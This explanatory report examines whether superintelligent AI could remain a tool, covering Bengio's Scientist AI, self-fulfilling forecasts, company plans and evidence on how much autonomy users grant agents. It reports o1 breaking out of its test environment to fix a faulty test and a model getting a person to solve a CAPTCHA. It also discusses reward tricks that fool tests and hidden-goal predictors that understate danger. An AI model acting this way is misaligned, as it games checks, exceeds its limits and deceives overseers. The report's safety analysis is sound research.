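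They expect the preference for short theories to help as well. Describing a hidden agenda would add bits to a theory, and ten extra bits would cut the theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. This argument applies to the theories, but a separate neural network estimates the answers. Developers do not choose that network's billions of internal numbers by writing out the shortest description, so a hidden agenda there might not carry the same penalty.

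### What exists so far

LawZero has published mostly theory. The 2026 paper contains definitions, requirements and a proof, but no results from a trained Scientist AI. Much of the safety argument depends on the labelling of data, but Bengio and colleagues list what the labelling software must do without giving a finished algorithm. In 2025 they noted that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only on specialized problems, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI models.

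The full design also requires training a new model from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that, at the launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models and then seek the resources to train at the scale of the largest AI companies. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments have since provided C$300 million, partly for computing. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers were still building the system.

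In a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin mentions the objection that Scientist AI might arrive too late to matter because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio replies that it need not cost more than existing designs and that developers could build it in stages. As a first stage, he and his colleagues proposed adapting existing language models to act as guardrails for other AI systems. They admit these guardrails would be less reliable because the underlying models imitate people.

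The case that a general superintelligence could work this way therefore rests on an argument about what a certain kind of training would produce. Programs like AlphaFold show that a superhuman tool is possible in a single field, but nobody has tested whether the approach extends to every field.

### Forecasts that come true because people read them

An oracle affects the world only through the people who read its answers. Suppose a regulator publishes the oracle's forecast of whether a bank will fail. If the forecast is above 30%, frightened customers withdraw so much money that the bank has a 99% chance of failing. If it is 30% or below, they stay calm and the chance is 5%. Forecasts of 99% and 5% would therefore both be accurate.

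The two forecasts would not score equally well. If the system forecasts p and the true chance is q, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

An accurate forecast makes the first term zero. The remaining term is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the high forecast and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the low one. The high forecast has about a fifth of the error because it makes the outcome almost certain. Training that rewards accuracy after publication therefore favours the forecast that causes the failure, even if nobody involved wants the bank to fail. Logarithmic loss, the other common measure, also favours the high forecast, with a loss of 0.056 compared with 0.199 for the low one.

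Some of the usual precautions for oracles would not help either. Sarma and Hay list several from earlier work, including allowing only yes-or-no answers and resetting the system after each question so that it cannot manipulate anyone over a long period. Even with both in place, one published "yes" could start the run on the bank.

Consequence invariance removes the reward for causing the bank to fail, because the Predictor never trains on the results of its own published forecasts. But two answers would still be accurate, so there must be some way to choose between them. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking a counterfactual question, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the forecast. If the answer is 5%, the regulator can publish it and it will stay accurate, because it only describes the case where nobody saw the forecast.

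Counterfactual questions can be useful even when the published answer turns out wrong. Suppose the bank has a 60% chance of failing without a warning, but a forecast above 30% would make the government rescue it and cut the chance to 2%. No published forecast can then be accurate. The counterfactual answer, 60%, would be far too high once the government had read it, but it would prompt the rescue. The approach becomes harder to use as people come to rely on the AI. After years in which every bank has followed its forecasts, a world where nobody reads them may be difficult to describe without contradicting the data.

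In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the regulator published each possible number, and the scaffold looks for a number that would still be accurate after publication. If it finds several, it chooses by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. That rule would select 5%. The guardrail also compares each forecast with saying nothing. If silence leaves the chance of failure at 5%, publishing 99% would multiply the odds of failure by almost 1,900, from 1:19 to 99:1, so the guardrail would withhold that forecast.

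If no forecast would be accurate, the scaffold can publish the one that misses by least, but this seemingly neutral rule can decide whether a bank survives. In the rescue example, using whole percentages, a forecast of 31% would miss by 29 points and a forecast of 30% would miss by 30, so the scaffold would publish 31% and the government would step in. But if the rescue cut the chance of failure to zero, 31% would miss by 31 points. The scaffold would then publish 30%, there would be no rescue, and the bank would probably fail. The guardrail would not block the 30% forecast, because publishing no forecast would have been just as bad.

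These remedies work best when the system can predict how readers will react and the designers have anticipated the harm. Withholding a forecast could itself cause a panic if customers knew that the AI withholds forecasts that would cause one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail deliberately takes consequences into account. Their design is an improvement because it moves the choice between outcomes out of the model and into rules that people can read and change, but somebody still has to make that choice.

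Karnofsky's tool could handle the original example quite well because it is supposed to show alternatives. A regulator who saw both forecasts and their consequences could choose the lower one, but only if the tool recognized that there were two answers and explained the difference honestly. Drexler would compare answers from separate services, but several accurate forecasters could all say 99% if each expected the others to. Aguirre's ban would not cover the problem, since a narrow forecasting program with no autonomy could start a bank run. His plan would still allow lighter regulation of such programs, though.

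### Planning inside a predictor

A system can learn to plan even if its developers train it only to predict. It has to work out which moves are good to predict a chess champion's next move, and it has to follow a company's plans to predict what the company will do. Bengio and colleagues accept this and want Scientist AI to understand agents, including deceptive ones. Bengio has compared it to a psychologist who studies harmful behaviour without behaving that way.

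The danger is that the system might acquire a goal of its own. Training favours whatever internal process gives accurate predictions, and developers usually can't tell what that process is. It might be an "inner optimizer", a part of the network that pursues some other goal and predicts well because accurate predictions serve that goal. Such a system could answer almost every question honestly and understate the danger only when the truth would interfere with its goal.

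The main result of the 2026 paper is a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of a named harm by more than a set amount, even with the guardrail in place. They prove that, under their assumptions,

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

R is the highest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the Predictors that could exist before training are grouped by the size of their errors. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

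They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. Suppose harm required a Predictor to understate the danger in 20 separate questions, with a one-in-ten chance of doing so each time. If the errors were independent, the chance of making all 20 would be one in a hundred billion billion. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

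The weak point is that the errors may not be independent. If a Predictor wrongly concluded that a dangerous AI system was trustworthy, that one mistake could lower its estimate of the risk in all 20 questions. The formula accounts for such links through a larger R or C, but the proof doesn't show how large either is. Bengio and colleagues say nobody can calculate them directly in practice. A search for dangerous Predictors might show that they are more common than expected, but finding none would not prove that they are rare.

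The result also leaves out some important harms, including mistakes caused by missing data and harm that a single answer can cause, such as a forecast that starts a bank run. It applies only to a single Predictor, so several interacting Predictors might behave differently.

The Explainer offers some further protection. A false conclusion would need supporting claims whose probabilities are consistent with all the Predictor's other outputs, so a lie should increase the Predictor's training error somewhere. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio claims that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. He and his colleagues concede in the paper that the network might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words and that the Explainer would not reveal.

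Drexler relies on short tasks, fixed budgets and separate systems, which would make it hard for a plan to continue from one job to the next. This protection is weaker if companies build all their services from one model, because the copies may share a hidden goal. Karnofsky's proposal helps less here because it assumes that people know what calculation the tool performs. Aguirre assumes the opposite, that developers can neither fully understand nor predict advanced AI, so he proposes keeping general, autonomous systems below the level at which a hidden goal could become catastrophic. His approach depends least on unproven theory, but it means giving up superintelligence for now.

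### Turning the tool into an agent

Even a system with no hidden goals can become part of an agent. A program like the one in the office building would also work with Scientist AI, because it would supply the memory and lasting goal that the designers left out.

Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of Scientist AI to check each question and answer. This copy would consider several plausible readings of the safety rules and block an answer that looked too dangerous under any of them. The checker would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks. It would also have to consider the combined risk of many answers. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of a disaster by 5%, each might seem acceptable, but together they would multiply the odds by about 130. In their 2026 paper, the researchers leave the details of how to limit this combined risk to future work.

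A guardrail protects people only while whoever runs the system keeps it switched on. A government, or a thief who had copied the model, could remove it to build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues accept that technology alone can't prevent this, and they call for laws and international treaties. Their safety proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the Predictor.

Bengio used to present the system only as an alternative to agents. According to Wiblin's summary, he has since extended the design and believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that separate, auditable code would handle actions such as searching and using tools. The Predictor itself might have no goals, but the whole system would be an agent rather than a tool. It could still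 be much safer than an agent whose goals are hidden in a neural network.

Drexler expects that people will also build agents. He argues that a world with superhuman services could use them for security, so it need not be defenseless against the first superintelligent agent. That depends on defenders having the services first and using them in time. Karnofsky's approach would also give people a powerful tool before they had an agent, and they could ask the tool what a proposed agent was likely to do.

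Aguirre would make it illegal or expensive to turn a model into an agent. His cap on the computing power for running AI would matter more here than his cap on training, because the program that does the conversion requires no new training. Stopping someone from running a million copies would be fairly easy, but a single agent might use no more computing power than an ordinary question-answering service, so inspectors would have to look at what the system was doing as well as how many chips it used.

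A superintelligent system need not act on its own conclusions. But anyone who controls a superintelligent tool could probably turn it into an agent with far less effort than it took to build. So it would remain a tool only as long as everyone with access chose to keep it one, or the law could stop anyone who tried to change it.

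## Why might superintelligent systems be built as agents?

People who control a superintelligent tool might turn it into an agent because an agent would be worth more to them. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that they will always face pressure to do so. He expects agents to be more useful because they can act without waiting for people. He also expects them to be more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. If agents are more intelligent, even a company that only wants good answers has a reason to build one.

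### The cost of waiting

High-frequency trading programs buy and sell in fractions of a second. Gwern points out that if a human check takes half the time of each decision, improving the program can at most double the trading speed. A rival firm without the check doesn't have this limit.

Waiting for human review also delays slower work. If an AI takes a hundred one-minute steps, and a person spends ten minutes reviewing each step before the next begins, the job takes 1,100 minutes. Making the AI ten times faster would save only 8% of that time, and even an AI that worked instantly would save only 9%. Reviewing only every twentieth step would save far more time.

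| | Review after every step | Review after every twentieth step |
|---|---|---|
| One minute per step | 1,100 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Six seconds per step | 1,010 minutes | 60 minutes |

Cutting the reviews makes the job about seven times faster with the slower AI and about 17 times faster with the faster one, so the temptation to drop reviews grows as AI improves. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar across the economy, with tasks that still need people becoming bottlenecks and companies facing more pressure to automate them.

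Among other simplifications, the example assumes that reviewing twenty steps takes no longer than reviewing one. If the reviewer read all twenty as carefully as before, each review would take 200 minutes and the saving would disappear.

It also assumes that the AI makes no mistakes. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error, and the AI has to redo all the steps since the last review whenever the reviewer finds one. The fast job with five reviews then takes about 73 minutes on average instead of 60. If the chance of error is 20%, almost every batch of twenty steps contains a mistake and the job takes about 87 hours, compared with 21 hours when the person reviews every step. Long stretches of unsupervised work therefore save time only if the AI is fairly reliable.

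The largest omission is the harm from errors that nobody catches in time. Reviewing every step of the fast job takes 950 extra minutes. If that prevents one serious mistake in every hundred jobs, it is worth doing when the mistake would be worse than losing about 1,600 hours of the reviewer's time. Deleting a customer database might easily be that harmful, but a clumsy sentence in a draft would not. The timing of the review also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, it has notified the person but given them no control.

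People may also miss the errors they are supposed to catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

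Anthropic sells this product and used the results to justify asking for fewer approvals. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But the decline during a session is plausible. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less well when requests are frequent or rushed. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted that they often approve requests without much thought when in a hurry.

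Sometimes a person who reviews an AI's suggestions makes the result worse. Gwern describes chess contests in which people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square. Chess has a fixed goal, though, while a malaria plan involves choices about whom to help. A health minister who reviews the plan may know less about mosquitoes than the AI and still have to decide whose villages get help first.

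The first part of Gwern's argument is therefore strong for work with many quick, reversible steps. It is weaker where a single step can do great harm, and it is no reason to remove people from decisions that come up once a month.

### Learning by choosing

In the second part of his argument, Gwern counts any choice a system makes about its own work as an action, such as which part of a photograph to examine or which experiment to run next. Good choices can save a lot of effort. Suppose a chemist knows that a compound breaks down somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the temperature to within one degree. She needs about a thousand tests if she fixes them all in advance, but only ten if she picks each one after seeing the last result. She can start at 500 and halve the remaining range every time, and ten halvings are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

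Finding such a boundary to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε tests if they are fixed in advance, but only log₂(1/ε) if each is chosen based on earlier results. Gwern cites gaps of this size on toy problems from research on active learning, in which a system asks for the data it would learn most from. For more ordinary experiments, he cites improvements of 50% or more over dividing the tests evenly.

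Some skills rarely appear in data that a system did not help collect. A robot arm that moves at random almost never grips anything, so a record of its movements would contain few successes to learn from. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and improve. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that were not in the human games.

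Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Gwern also accepts that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing power to train, which the proof doesn't take into account.

A more serious problem is that most of these choices have no effect outside the computer. A model that decides which part of a photograph to examine is not an agent in the sense that worries people. AlphaGo chose its own moves in millions of simulated games, but it made no decisions outside Go. A developer could get many of the benefits Gwern lists and still leave every decision about the world to people.

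Real experiments require action in the world, but a tool can propose them and leave people to carry them out, as Scientist AI is meant to. Whether this puts the tool at a disadvantage depends on how long the experiments take. Ten requests for permission hardly matter if each of the chemist's tests takes a day, but if each takes a second, the system would spend nearly all its time waiting. So for real experiments, the argument about intelligence depends on the argument about delay.

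Large language models also complicate the second part. They got most of their broad knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, without choosing what to read or acting on anything. Gwern writes that he thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents. GPT-3 is evidence that a predictor can easily be made to behave like an agent, but also that a system can become quite capable before it acts at all.

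### How reinforcement learning trains goal pursuit

Companies turn these predictors into capable agents largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. Suppose the task is to fix a faulty program. The model makes eight attempts, each consisting of dozens of steps such as reading files, editing code and running it. Two of the repaired programs pass an automatic test and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. In a simple version of the method, training then adjusts the model so that

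change in the likelihood of each step ∝ R − R̄

where R is the reward for the attempt that contained the step and R̄ is the average over all eight attempts, here 0.25. Training makes every step in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75. It makes every step in the failed attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. The process repeats over thousands of tasks.

A reward based only on the final outcome doesn't show the model which steps helped. In a successful attempt at fixing a bug, a foolish edit gets the same credit as the edit that fixed it. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) reports that most existing methods rely heavily on these rewards, and that this makes it harder for agents to correct errors along the way.

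Reinforcement learning on long tasks trains a model to pursue goals because it rewards only the final outcome. Over many different tasks, it reinforces the steps that generally lead to success, such as checking a result, trying again after a failure or finding a way round an obstacle. A model trained only to predict text is instead scored on each word, regardless of how the story ends. Reinforcement learning also rewards tricks that fool the test used to judge success.

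*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Another OpenAI model worked out how to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out of websites. These cases show persistence within a task, but they do not show that either model had a goal that outlasted it.

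Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* treats rewards as a way of adjusting a system during training, so the finished system need not seek rewards or want anything once its task is over. Drexler accepts that such systems could still be dangerous. Reinforcement learning on long tasks clearly produces systems that pursue the goals people give them, which is enough to make them agents. The evidence so far does not settle whether it also gives them lasting goals of their own.

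### Does it also improve plain answers?

If training a model as an agent made it better at answering questions, even developers building an oracle would want to train it that way. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on whether such training helps.

The most favourable evidence comes from *rStar2-Agent* (2025), which describes a model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The model's agentic reinforcement learning, in which it works with software tools, used only mathematics problems. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, still rose from 42.1% to 60.9%, while its performance on unrelated general tasks stayed about the same. Because the comparison is between the model before and after this training, it does not show how much of the gain came from using software tools and how much from practising long chains of reasoning,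 which an AI built as a tool could also do.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, found that with well-designed training of this kind, models with 4 billion parameters could outperform models with 32 billion. They compared the models on agentic reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how the small models would do on plain questions.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and then tested it on mathematics and science questions. Imitating successful behaviour did not consistently improve the model's scores, and adding ordinary reinforcement learning left them roughly unchanged. They improved only with an extra training objective designed to teach critical reasoning, which suggests that acting was not the main cause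 of the improvement.

The reverse effect is clearer. In experiments reported in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), skill at answering questions did not turn into skill at acting autonomously. A model first trained on difficult reasoning problems, without any examples of tool use, did much worse than a comparable model on most agent tasks, even after both had the same introductory training as agents. Adding examples of tool use at an earlier stage closed much of the gap, and later reinforcement learning became more stable and reached higher performance.

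Wrapping a program around a good question-answerer may produce a rather poor agent. That would make it harder to turn a tool into an agent, but it would also give developers who plan to sell agents a reason to include agent training from the start. The model behind their question-answering service will then probably have had that training too.

All these models are small by the standards of leading companies, and none is close to superintelligent. For now, the evidence supports a modest version of Gwern's second claim: practice with tools can improve a model's answers in related fields but does not reliably make it better at everything.

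### One agent or many services?

Drexler proposes dividing the work among many limited services, which would avoid the need for a single powerful agent. His critics think such an agent would outperform the services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) gives the writing of his own critique as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, built up from essays and conversations, and revise it as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing.

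The services could learn their own ways of dividing a job and passing information to each other. People might then no longer know what each service was doing, which Drexler's plan requires them to know. Ngo also points out that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If the services needed similar abilities, it would be more efficient to combine them in one system that could learn new tasks quickly.

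Experience with machine learning supported the critics. Rohin Shah noted in his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* that in computer vision and language processing, networks that learned a whole task from start to finish had beaten systems with separately designed parts. He still expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power.

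The services also need a coordinator. To build a hospital, for example, the coordinator would have to commission designs, compare them, hire builders and deal with problems for several years. Ngo argues that a coordinator able to handle any large job would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning ability and a long time horizon. Such a coordinator might be the kind of agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

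Drexler replies that human engineers divide design work much as his services would. A single opaque system hides the separate tasks but still has to do them, and separate parts make faults easier to find. He accepts that training on whole tasks works well for focused skills but expects broad abilities to come from combining those skills.

On coordination, he distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones. He agrees that competition will push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or making a trade, when AI is faster and better. Strategic decisions are less urgent, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. If an official takes a day to choose between plans that each last a year, the choice adds less than 0.3% to the time. People can also approve rapid responses in advance, as the United States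 does in its nuclear strategy. And the city wants a hospital that suits its residents, so the time spent asking them is part of designing it.

The critics were mostly right about breadth, since one large language model can do many kinds of work, but a company can still run that model as a thousand separate services with short tasks. Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy also weakens much of Gwern's argument that waiting for human decisions causes delay, because people can make the slower strategic decisions while AI systems handle the fast tactical ones.

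The harder problem is whether human choice would still matter. Ngo expects that once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company will have no reason to keep the executive. The combined system might then receive an open-ended goal, such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler also considers such a goal dangerous. Drexler thinks senior decision-makers will keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them, because handing it over would bring growing risks for little benefit. Shareholders who see a rival do better without an executive may disagree.

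A tool might itself recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user who asks a tool for the best plan a person could carry out with the available resources. Those resources include the AI, which may be better at the work than anyone on the staff, so the best plan for the malaria campaign might be to let the AI run it. The minister could rule out such plans, but she might then have to accept a worse one.

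### Pressures against autonomy

Gwern accepts that legal regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Liability could have a large effect. Suppose a company pays $50 for a human to review each task, and the review prevents a $1 million accident that would happen once in 10,000 tasks. Without the review, the expected damage is $100 per task. A company that must pay all of it will keep the reviewer. If the law makes the company pay only a tenth, its expected cost is $10 per task and it saves money by dropping the review. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes would therefore favour tools most where accidents are expensive.

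In some fields the law already requires people to take part. Drexler gives the example of biomedical research, where laws, regulations and institutional rules typically require people to oversee medical treatment and experiments on living subjects. An AI company cannot gain an advantage there by removing those people unless the rules change or it moves to a country with weaker ones.

Unreliability strongly limits the use of agents today. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites earlier work in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because an early error could spread and force them to start again. This limit weakens as systems improve, so it is a poor reason to expect a superintelligence to remain a tool. Failures that many copies share are an exception.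 Gwern mentions a whole drone fleet being hacked, which greater skill at the drones' ordinary task would not prevent.

Many customers also want to stay in control, mainly of the direction of the work. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. This fits Drexler's distinction quite well, since people are attentive when they choose what to do and much less so when they approve each step. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* thought that watching an agent too closely turned the user into a maintainer of the AI.

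In other fields, a prediction is all anyone needs. A meteorologist cannot change tomorrow's weather, and biologists can use the protein structures that AlphaFold predicts for thousands of purposes. Gwern replies that people usually want the result, not the advice. Drivers would rather be at their destination than have good directions. He is right about driving, but a drug company that wants a cure still has to run trials, which may take years, so an agent that picked the candidate drugs and started the trials itself would save very little time compared with a tool that ranked them.

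### How much autonomy people grant

The best evidence on how much autonomy people choose to give AI comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses records of the company's own products. It found that people grant more autonomy as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

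Experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between one human message and the next), compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to supervise the program as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. Some may simply have disliked the default setting, which required them to approve every action, and changed it.

The median length of these stretches of work was about 45 seconds in early 2026. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January, up from under 25 minutes in the autumn, and then became somewhat shorter. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that people grant its models less autonomy than the models could handle. However, faster models finish sooner, and users may have given them harder jobs, so the length of a stretch is only a rough measure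 of autonomy.

Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions, and no other field for more than a few per cent. In software, people can test the results and undo most mistakes, so the figures may be a poor guide to how much autonomy hospitals or governments would allow. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and it had no information about checks made outside the recorded data.

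By the summer, many people had stopped reviewing individual actions. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. From 14 August, it made automated checks the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so the program now goes ahead with actions classified as safe by the checks. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and users can switch back to manual approval.

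Anthropic says users of the automated mode on its team and enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes. These users chose the mode, so they may have been more productive anyway. Even so, a gain of that size would give competitors a reason to follow. It is far smaller than the seventeenfold gain in the review example, probably because people were already approving most requests quickly.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action in long tasks. It recommends requiring human decisions where the risk is high or the action is hard to reverse, and relaxing those requirements only as an agent proves reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who rely on agents may lose the skills and awareness needed to supervise them. Users could then give an agent more autonomy because of its good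 record, just as they were becoming less able to judge whether the agent deserved it.

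## Which roles are companies and governments preparing for?

OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic have each publicly described the advanced AI they want to build. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic describe agents. Only Microsoft makes limited autonomy part of the design.

| Company and goal | Who sets the goal | What the system does alone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | People set the priorities today | Research under human supervision | March 2028 |
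| Meta: "personal superintelligence" | Each user, though a self-improving system would direct its own goals | Works for its user day and night | "In the next few years" (August 2026) |
| Microsoft: "humanist superintelligence" | People, usually one field at a time | Limited, but Microsoft has not said where the limits lie | None overall; "the next few years" for medicine (November 2025) |
| Anthropic: a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Whoever assigns the task | Tasks that last up to weeks | As early as 2026 (October 2024) |

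### What the four companies describe

OpenAI's target is the narrowest. *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that works under human supervision on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. The Information traced the target date to a prediction by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028.

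In 2026, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. This does not commit the company to leaving those decisions to people in 2028. OpenAI also says that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and that the benefits of automated research are not a sufficient reason to get there fast.

Meta wants to give everyone an agent. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first set out the idea in July 2025 in *Personal Superintelligence*, where he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". A year later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he described an agent that knows its user's goals and works on their health, career and finances. His own agent plans recipes for him and his daughter each weekend and orders the ingredients.

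Zuckerberg calls superintelligence a tool, but a system that pursues a standing goal and buys things along the way is an agent. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, also rejects the word, because the system takes part in a family's most intimate moments. "It's not a tool," she told Fortune's Mia Osmonbekov in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (2026). Her objection would apply even if the system asked permission before each purchase.

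Zuckerberg doubts that any single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people's values conflict. He would distribute many and let them check each other. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer than they are now. The analogy is weaker where attacking is easier than defending. For example, one person with a dangerous virus could do harm that a million people with their own superintelligences could not undo. For biology, Zuckerberg proposes controlling physical materials and developing cures faster, and he says he would change the strategy if harmful cases appeared.

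His plan also includes a very different role for AI, as a system that directs its own goals. He writes that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement does this "by definition", and that a company that refuses to allow it will fall behind. Meta would therefore give such a system enough of the company's computing power to compete and keep the large majority for people's own goals.

Zuckerberg's own figures show how fragile that majority could be. He supposes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. If it kept that advantage to itself and ran on a share x of the world's computing power, it would match everyone else combined when

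100x = 1 − x

which gives a share of about 1%. With 10%, it would have about 11 times as much effective computing power as everyone else. A majority of the chips would protect people only if their own agents received the same improvements quickly. Zuckerberg hopes that several companies would reach this stage at about the same time, but he sees no clear way to rely on a superintelligence that people do not direct.

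The phrase "by definition" is also wrong if self-improvement means any loop in which AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI's planned AI researcher would be part of such a loop, but people would still choose its goals. Giving the system its own goals is a separate decision, and Meta could decide against it.

Microsoft's plan comes closest to keeping superintelligence a tool. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, describes subordinate systems that tend to specialize in one field and have "real restrictions on autonomy". The company is willing to give up some capability to keep people in control, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). The plan resembles Drexler's limited services and would satisfy Aguirre's demand that nobody combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

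Suleyman's main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the case challenges published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20% for human doctors. Those cases are unusually difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would diagnose ordinary patients. A system that excelled only at medicine would also be too narrow to meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

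Suleyman does not specify the restrictions. His description could fit both a medical system that suggests a diagnosis and one that orders the blood test and prescribes the drug, which are different roles. He also wants to offer everyone an AI companion with the broad job of helping to "get things done". He acknowledges that companies with less safe designs may be able to move faster, a problem that Microsoft cannot solve alone.

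Anthropic's best-known account is an older essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024. In it, Dario Amodei imagined millions of copies of a model that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Each copy would work independently on assigned tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a capable employee would. Amodei thought this could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. A single copy would fall short of the DeepMind standard for superintelligence, though the millions of copies together might meet it.

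### How much research the companies already delegate

Public tests show little about how much of their own research these companies hand over to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which requires an AI to rerun the code behind a published paper and obtain the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later, but repeating an experiment is only a small part of research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures about their own staff.

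In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent per researcher running day and night would produce a figure of 3. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns that the number measures how much work OpenAI gives agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

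Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so people probably intervene even more often in tasks that would take days. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. On Morris and colleagues' scale, this intern is mostly a consultant or a collaborator.

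These success rates come from an AI classifier and leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If uncertain sessions failed more often than the rest, the published rates are too high. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which could explain part of the rise.

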